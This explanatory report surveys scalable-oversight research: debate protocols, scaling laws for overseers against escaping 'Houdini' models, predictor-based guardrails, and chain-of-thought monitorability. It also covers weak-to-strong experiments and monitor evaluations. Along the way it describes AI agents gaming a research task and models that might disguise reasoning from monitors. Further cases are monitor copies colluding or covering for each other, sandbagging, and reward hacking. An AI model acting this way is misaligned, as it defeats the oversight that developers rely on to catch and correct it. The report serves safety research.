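Cryptography provides a simple example. Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again. The debate almost always ends on a range that contains no factor, so Alice wins.

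Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because an honest proof would look very different from Alice's. But in their physics questions, the dishonest arguments resembled honest ones, which could also be long and depend on every step. They concluded that debate can justify trusting an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and 50 are checked at random. If one wrong step is enough to ruin the argument, the checks have a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when 100 steps are wrong, the checks will almost certainly find at least one of them.

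*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, a debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which for a large program would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead makes Bob's task easier. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She scores in proportion to his error if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. In the early rounds, his error is the gap between his estimate for a claim and the probability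 implied by his later estimates for its parts. In the last round, it is the gap between his estimate and a human judgment.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, so her average gain is zero. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because Bob can admit that he does not know where the flaw is.

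Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average score with computing effort comparable to hers, except that their bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits her claims into very few subclaims at a time.

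An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. Seventeen of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies supported the drug, one wrong study would overturn the claim, and ρ would be 50.

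The protocol rejects correct arguments if the only available way to split them is unstable. Mathematical proofs are an example, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts separately. In a monitor, this caution would cause false alarms rather than missed misbehaviour. That is safer, but frequent false alarms could make the monitor unusable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

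*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, so his chance of following the lie through d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, and 5,000 debates would expose the lie about 99% of the time. Checking every claim in a five-level argument with 99 subclaims per split would take about 9.5 billion checks.

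This protocol has stronger guarantees. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the result holds for every question, whereas the prover-estimator result holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only returns answers. To handle less stable arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people reach their judgments.

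Even so, the theorems show only that a good honest strategy exists. Training might not find it, and partly for this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory. The proofs also assume that the final human judgments are correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still cause harm by disclosing information that they should not.

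Debate would also be difficult to use for monitoring agents, because a debater has to defend a claim, and an agent that deletes a file has not made one. A developer could require the agent to justify each risky step before taking it, while a second model argues against the step. This would suit a monitor that blocks actions better than one that reviews them afterward, although several rounds of argument would slow each check.

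### Oversight as a contest of skill

Debate theory is about whether an honest side can win. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often an overseer would win and how quickly its chances would fall as the model it watched became more capable. They call the overseer the Guard and the model trying to defeat it the Houdini.

They measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

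p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If Houdini is rated 400 points higher than the Guard, the exponent is 1, so the Guard wins 1 time in 11, or about 9% of the time. The Guard's chance of winning would be 24% with a gap of 200 points and 1% with a gap of 800.

A model's skill at oversight may not rise at the same rate as its general capability. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, and compared those ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model had mastered the game. Whether oversight gets easier or harder as both sides improve depends on whether the Guard's line or the Houdini's line is steeper.

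Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of overseers, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of the same general capability, and each point of general capability adds one point to both game ratings. If the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, that Guard would oversee it directly at a 400-point deficit, with a 9% chance of success. In a chain of four steps, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points more capable, so it has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time. The chance of winning all four contests is 33%, which is much better than direct oversight but still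 makes failure more likely than success. Without the initial 400-point advantage, a single step would be the best choice.

The team had language models play four games and used the results to predict how often the best chain would succeed against a target 400 points more capable in general:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general capability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
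| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret opponent through discussion | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

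Debate scores far higher than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The 9.4% for Wargames is close to the 9% in the chess-style calculation only by coincidence, because 400 points of general capability convert to a different number of points in each game.

These percentages are weak evidence about real monitors. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the predictions for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond anything the team observed. Engels and colleagues tested each step separately and assumed that the steps of a chain would be independent. The Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and an AI that can tell a good story about an escape may not be able to carry one out.

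In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from less capable models. This makes the overall trend, which suggests that attackers gain more from capability than defenders do, less worrying than it first appears.

A more basic objection is that a developer can give the monitor an advantage. The developer can let the monitor read the watched model's reasoning and activations, run it several times and limit what the agent is allowed to do. If the Guard is rated 400 points below the Houdini, an advantage worth 200 points would raise the Guard's chance of winning from 9% to 24%. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that Guards start with an advantage and gain more from general capability than Houdinis do. If the watched models improve faster than the monitors, they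 will eventually overcome a fixed advantage.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if a developer has to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight had a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance of avoiding failure would drop below half after 69 rounds.

### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is developing a different kind of overseer called Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A monitor that is itself an agent might have goals that conflict with its job. Scientist AI would instead only explain and predict, with no goals of its own. To use it as a guardrail, a developer would ask it how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. If a is the action, c is the context and τ is a threshold that the developer has chosen, the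 rule is

reject a if P(harm | a, c) > τ

With a threshold of 0.1%, for example, an agent could delete a folder of old logs if the predictor estimated the risk at 0.02%, but not a database with no backup if the estimate was 3%. The same rule could apply to the predictor's own answers, with a second copy of the predictor checking the first.

The estimate may be wrong, and a cautious developer would want an upper limit on the true risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a set of different theories of how the world works. One option is to average the theories' predictions, weighted equally. Suppose five theories give probabilities of harm of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 6%. The average is about 1.3%, so a guardrail with a 2% threshold would allow the action. If the guardrail used the highest estimate instead, it would reject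 the action. The highest estimate is an upper limit on the true probability as long as one of the theories is correct.

The guarantee fails if the correct theory isn't among those the guardrail considers. Adding more theories makes it more likely that the correct one is included, but also that at least one theory predicts disaster from a harmless action. A guardrail that followed the most pessimistic theory in a very large set might reject almost every action. To be useful, it would have to discard theories that the evidence has made implausible while keeping the correct one.

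*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea of a predictor whose answers do not depend on their consequences. A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer by comparing the probability of harm, p, if the system answers with the probability if it abstains. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. If the probability of harm is 0.1% when the system abstains and 0.2% when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold the answer, although an absolute limit of 1% would let it through. If the probability is 5% either way, the guardrail would release the answer, whereas the absolute limit would block it without reducing the risk.

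This version assumes that abstaining is reasonably safe. If doing nothing is also risky, as it might be for an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's network, the developer has to choose the threshold separately and give the agent a safe default action.

One of the main objections to the whole approach is that it requires a definition of harm. If the time-zone agent's developer defined harm as lost data or stolen passwords, the guardrail would let the agent change a test, although the faulty function might cause damage months later. In the 2026 paper, the designer specifies a harmful event, and the definition does not have to be perfect for the paper's purposes. But the guardrail can only guard against that event, so a bad definition would still make it a bad monitor.

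Calibration is another difficulty. A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time, which is hard to check for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a class of actions causes harm less than once in 10,000 times, a developer would have to observe about 30,000 of them without a harmful result. Small errors also matter if an agent proposes many plans and carries out those that pass, because the predictor will have underestimated the risk of a disproportionate number of those. Even with accurate estimates, an agent that took 100,000 actions, each with a risk just under 0.1%, would cause harm close to 100 times on average.

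The approach could also require a lot of computation. An activation probe can look for signs of known misbehaviour with little computation, but a predictor has to work out what an action will lead to. To judge a sophisticated plan, it may need to understand the plan about as well as the agent does, and it would have to weigh several theories for every action. The approach removes the risk that the overseer pursues its own goals, but it may still need a highly capable overseer.

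### Why reasoning might stay readable

An overseer needs less skill if the model it watches writes down what it is doing. Korbak and colleagues say that models do this on some tasks because they have to and on others out of habit. These two reasons are not equally likely to last as models improve.

A rough example shows why some tasks require written reasoning. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each can carry out one step that depends on the step before. The model can then complete at most 100 dependent steps for each token it writes, so a plan with 10,000 such steps requires at least 100 tokens. More capable models may take on more ambitious plans, which would require more writing. But a new model that had 200 layers, or could do the same task in half as many steps, would need as few as 50 tokens. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to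 reason more internally.

The argument also does not guarantee that anyone can understand the text, because a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models use language much as people do because they learned it from human writing, but different training could change this.

The habit of reasoning aloud is more fragile than the need to do so, because a model could drop the habit without losing any ability. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring so far comes from models needing to reason in writing and how much from habit. If habit explains most of it, good results with today's models are weak evidence about later ones. When a task does not require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is also poor evidence that the model is safe.

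Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could make reasoning less readable:

- **More reinforcement learning.** If developers reward only the final result, nothing pushes the model to keep its reasoning in clear English, and heavier training could make it drift away from ordinary language.
- **Direct training on the reasoning.** Developers may reward a chain of thought for being short, polite or free of offensive content. The model could then learn to write reasoning that meets those standards but no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions.
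- **Indirect pressure.** The same network weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too.
- **New architectures.** Some experimental models feed their internal activations back into the network without first turning them into words. These models can carry out long chains of reasoning without writing anything, which removes the necessity altogether.
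- **Awareness of monitoring.** A model that knows someone is reading its reasoning might stop thinking aloud where it can, and deliberately disguise its reasoning where it can't.

A developer has some control over most of these. Korbak and colleagues recommend measuring monitorability during development, publishing the results and considering them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, for example, the developer could go back to an earlier version. They also think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if training the model's reasoning directly made the model substantially safer.

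## Experiments in which weaker or similar models oversee others

Researchers can study the oversight of more capable models before any model surpasses people. They have a weaker existing model supervise or judge a stronger one, then compare the result with known answers. Other experiments pair models of similar ability, or have a model judge its own work, to test whether an overseer misses the mistakes it would make itself.

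### Weak labels for a strong model

To monitor very capable agents, a developer could train an equally capable model, but the people or weaker models that label its training examples will make mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an early project of OpenAI's Superalignment team, tested whether a strong model could do better than the labels it learned from.

They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

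PGR = (result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly. The large model answers 90% correctly after training on correct answers and 75% after training on the small model's labels. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if the labels had been correct.

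A student can beat its teacher because it learned a lot about the task in its original training. A model that can write working date functions can probably also recognise a dishonest change to a test. The labels only have to indicate which distinction the developer cares about, and rough labels may be good enough for that.

The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, large models recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The models did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This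 is discouraging for monitoring, because judging another model's answers is the closest of the three tasks to a monitor's job.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results with simple changes. One change was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. They also tried a chain in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one, similar to the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues later modelled. The chain helped considerably with chess, a little with the language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences.

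Students learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as it began to reproduce the errors in the teacher's labels. Stopping at the right moment would have avoided some of this, but nobody can find that moment without the correct answers. Larger students, however, copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did.

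Future models may copy their supervisors' errors more easily. Burns and colleagues point out that a very capable model would probably predict a human labeller's answers well, whereas little in the training of today's large models teaches them how small models go wrong. Today's models have also been trained on a lot of human writing about similar tasks, which may make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Both differences suggest that the method would work less well on models that surpass people.

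### Agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents work on this research problem. The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and the task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built from Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each was given its own vague starting idea, and all had access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned the PGR for each set of predictions they submitted. Their best result was 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

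The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The researchers also tuned known methods, whereas the agents could invent their own. In the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues add that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test itself.

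One of the methods the agents found shows how a student can correct its teacher. It estimates how reliable the weak model is on different kinds of example, then weighs each label against the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the weak model prefers answer A and is right about 70% of such cases, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

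(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

The method would therefore teach the student to lean towards B, despite the label. It does this twice, each time using the newly trained student to improve the estimates. Its PGR was 0.78.

Anthropic tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the strong model's own predictions on the production data were too uncertain to override bad labels. In the example above, a strong model that gave A a 48% chance would leave the probability at 68%, and the weak model's label would stand. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the strong model's predictions might have helped.

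Anthropic says in its summary that it used the agents' most effective method for this test, but according to the full report, it used the one that scored 0.78. The disappointing result is therefore only indirect evidence about the method that scored 0.97, which did transfer to other small-scale tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

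The agents also sometimes gamed the task. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak teacher. On coding, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see whether they worked. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them, and the agents found new tricks after the team patched the old ones. People could still understand the methods the agents proposed, but if later agents design oversight methods that people cannot follow, that work will need oversight too.

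### The value of a known answer

Because researchers already know the correct answers, they can compare dozens of methods objectively in a week. They can also tell when a student has only learned to repeat its teacher's errors. The tests help rule out methods that work on only one kind of data, as the second-best method's failure on coding shows. However, a method that fails on one model may still work on another. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but they think these ideas might work on more capable ones.

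This result depended partly on having the correct answers. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 by trying many ideas and keeping those that scored well. A developer overseeing work that nobody can check could not calculate a PGR, and so could not tell which of the agents' ideas to keep. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy, but that approach also needs a score that people trust.

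These experiments also barely test concealment. The strong models gave wrong answers because they had learned from bad labels, and they had no incentive to hide correct answers. According to Transformer, Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, conceded in January 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman.

### Debate in front of a weak judge

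A developer can help the weak overseer instead of training a strong model on weak labels. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one strong model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. Judges also answered the same questions without help.

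Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, because half the time the judge hears a one-sided case for the wrong answer. Most judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in questions on mathematics or logic, debate made little or no difference to judges of middling ability, and the weakest judge did better without it.

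In the version most relevant to monitoring, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. An agent that explains its own actions to a monitor is in much the same position. If the time-zone agent gave a fluent reason for changing the test, a weak monitor might well accept it. When a second model argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing when the first was wrong, although they also rejected a few more correct answers.

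These mixed results did not show when debate is worth the extra resources. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) partly answered this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy acted as a critic who could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

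The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. This was possible even with a large gap in ability. In one successful pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did far less checking of its own once it could read the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before using a critic.

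They also found that further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, which makes the method much more practical for a monitor that has to approve an agent's actions while the agent waits.

More rounds of debate may be worthwhile during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a judge model supplies the reward. With a weakened judge, the trained model was more accurate if a critic took part, and more accurate still if the first debater could reply to the critic. With that reply, the weakened judge produced a model nearly as good as the one the standard judge produced with only a critic. The reply did not improve results with the standard judge. Extra rounds might help more in training because the model gradually learns what persuades its judge, so the judge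 needs more help than it would with a fixed opponent.

People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports on 507 people who judged claims about unfamiliar technology, some of them after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate made no significant difference. With two options per question, 57.6% is still a poor score for an overseer, though the study deliberately chose topics that many people would start out wrong about.

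The AI judges were much more accurate to begin with. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance. A judge that is already right 85% of the time has more correct answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could overturn. The comparison therefore shows that a debate which helps an uninformed person may not help a well-informed model, but it doesn't prove that people are better judges.

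### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An overseer can be as capable as the model it watches and still fail if the two are wrong about the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this overlap called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

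κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. The agreement expected by chance, for questions with n options, is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

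Suppose two models each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly, with complete confidence. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they instead agree on 94%, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. In 100 questions, each model makes ten mistakes, and they share seven of them, compared with an average of one if their errors were independent. If the second model checked the first one's answers against its own knowledge, it would miss those seven errors, even though it is 90% accurate.

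Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to thousands of difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One judge from the Qwen family, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Similarity and marks remained moderately correlated (0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge) after the team controlled for the judged models' accuracy, so accuracy alone does not explain the higher marks. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion.

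Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks in weak-to-strong training, the student also gained more when its mistakes overlapped less with its teacher's. Some of the gain came from knowledge that only the teacher had. On questions that the teacher got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers, the student was right 42% of the time. A student could in principle combine both models' knowledge, so the "strong ceiling" in the PGR formula is not a true upper limit.

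More worryingly, among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable models' mistakes overlapped more, even when the team compared only models from different developers. If this trend continues, independent monitors will become harder to find just as developers come to depend on them. However, the evidence is only a correlation, drawn from multiple-choice questions given to models available by early 2025. A monitor that makes the same chemistry mistakes as an agent could still detect that the agent had edited a test.

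### Leniency towards its own work

A model may also rate a fault leniently even when it is able to recognise it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code changes and other actions for correctness or risk. They kept each action the same and varied where it appeared in the conversation. In the neutral version, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appeared as something the model had just done.

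Models rated actions more favourably when the actions appeared to be their own, especially if the work was bad. In one test, the researchers measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen working code change above a randomly chosen faulty one. It did so 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when it rated its own change in answer to a follow-up question, and 89% when it wrote and rated the change in the same response. In another test, the bias made models five times more likely to approve insecure code they had written after following a malicious instruction planted in the files.

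Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the position of the work in the conversation, and letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce it. Developers can largely avoid the problem by copying the transcript into a new conversation and asking the model to judge the work there. OpenAI's Auto-review uses a separate agent as the reviewer, so the working agent does not approve its own requests. But a new conversation does not give the model knowledge it lacks, so it does not help catch errors that both agents would make.

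Developers can easily overlook this leniency because they often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues did this in the coding test, the format that had performed badly on the model's own work scored 99%. A developer who used such a test to set the alarm threshold could miss more faulty code than expected. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how large the effect would be after an agent had worked for hours.

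Khullar and colleagues stress that none of this requires a plan to deceive. A monitor that lets another copy's bad work through may look as if it is colluding when it has only judged the work too generously. A developer who has ruled out deliberate collusion could also wrongly assume that monitors won't fail in the same way.

### The strongest monitor or a different one

The debate experiments are evidence for using a capable overseer. The weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study gained nothing from debate, and a critic in Elasky and colleagues' study helped only if it was better than the judge at finding errors. A developer's strongest model is likely to be the best at following a long and technical session. But the agent often runs on that same model, so the monitor would share its gaps in knowledge and possibly its undesirable goals. If the model began to scheme, the copy acting as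 monitor could decline to report the copy acting as agent. Critics of this approach also argue that it is odd to rely on a model as a monitor when developers monitor that model because they do not fully trust it.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, accepts that this is a concern and says the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it. He still thinks the most powerful model should currently be the main monitor, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI finds is mostly agents fixating on completing their task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also has several other monitors, including older models, examine every session.

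This argument is reasonable for agents that cheat because they put too much weight on finishing a task. Such an agent isn't trying to protect other copies of itself, and a copy whose task is to find cheating may put just as much weight on finding it. The argument would be much weaker if the copies shared a goal beyond the task, because the monitor would then have a reason not to report misbehaviour. Developers also learn which kinds of misbehaviour are common partly from their monitors. If the strongest model covered for its copies, those cases would go unrecorded and the model would look like a safe choice. Developers need other kinds of monitors partly to check for this.

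How much a second monitor adds depends on how often it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose the strongest model catches 90 out of 100 cases of misbehaviour and an older model catches 70. If their misses are independent, the older model will catch seven of the ten cases the stronger one missed, for a combined recall of 97%. If those ten cases are difficult for any model, the older one might catch only two, for a combined recall of 92%. Either way, the older model will add false alarms. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions could together flag almost 2%.

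An older model from the same company may be less independent than it seems, since developers use existing models to help train new ones. Transformer describes a worry that this could pass on the existing models' blind spots. A small, cheap version of the newest model may be an even worse choice for a second opinion if the developer trained it to imitate the large one.

How the developer combines the verdicts also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that panels of AI judges were no more accurate after voting or discussion, even with more judges. In discussions among copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. This suggests that monitors should score a session before they see one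 another's verdicts, and that a lone alarm from a different model deserves a closer look.

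## Tests of how much a monitor can detect

To measure how much misbehaviour a monitor can detect, researchers need cases in which they already know what the watched model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of this kind across 24 environments, or kinds of task. One model performs a task, a second monitors it and answers a question about what it did, and the researchers check that answer against the facts. By keeping the monitor the same and changing the watched model, they can test whether a new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

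### How researchers know what the model did

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing about a task and check whether the model's answer changes. Suppose a model chooses option B on a chemistry question in 20% of runs, but in 80% of runs when the prompt mentions that a professor favours B. The remark must have caused most of the B answers in the second set of runs, and the monitor has to detect that influence. If the model gives a chemical argument for B and never mentions the professor, the monitor will probably miss the influence.

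Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions. If a mathematics problem can be solved only with one of two theorems, a model that solved it properly must have used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which. Outcome-property tests use a property that researchers can check in the finished work. The time-zone agent would suit this kind of test, because a program could compare the test file before and after the run, and the monitor would have to judge whether the agent had cheated.

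The suite deliberately includes tests of neutral behaviour, such as using a theorem. As models become better behaved, they produce fewer bad cases for a monitor to find, but they still solve mathematics problems. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows how well the neutral tests predict a monitor's performance on real misbehaviour.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is how completely the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. If a model multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. A monitor fails when the relevant information is missing from the reasoning or is in a form the monitor can't understand.

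### The score

OpenAI summarises the results with a measure called g-mean², which combines recall with the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so its square is simply the product:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and leaves 80% of the harmless ones alone scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

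Unlike precision, this score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it makes models easier to compare. But it is a poor guide to how a monitor would perform in use. A monitor with a recall of 73% and a false-positive rate of 1% also scores about 0.72. That monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 weekly sessions, while the monitor that catches 90% would raise about 20,000.

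Intervention tests need an adjustment because the model would have given some of the same answers without the intervention. If the model answers B at rate p₁ with the professor's remark and p₀ without it, the remark raises the rate by p₁ − p₀ = 0.6. Dividing this by p₁ gives 0.75, so the remark accounts for three quarters of the B answers that follow it, and a perfect monitor should not attribute all of them to the remark. The intervention version of the score adjusts for this ratio.

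Chance can also make a hint appear to influence a model when it does not. The researchers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Even if the hint has no effect, the hinted answer will be more common in the runs with the hint about half the time. The original method kept all those questions, so models lost marks when a monitor failed to find an influence that did not exist.

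Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 18 runs of each kind to decide whether a question counts, and the other 12 to calculate the score. A question counts if the effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error. A rise from 20% to 80% passes easily, but a rise from 30% to 40% does not, because chance often produces a difference that large in 18 runs. The score needs separate runs because a question that passes by luck has a smaller real effect than the first 18 runs suggest.

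The correction changed one worrying result from a large OpenAI training run, in which monitorability had appeared to fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). With the new method, too few questions showed a real effect after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging rather than learned to hide it, and the old method had counted ordinary wrong answers as concealed misbehaviour.

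### What the suite showed in 2025

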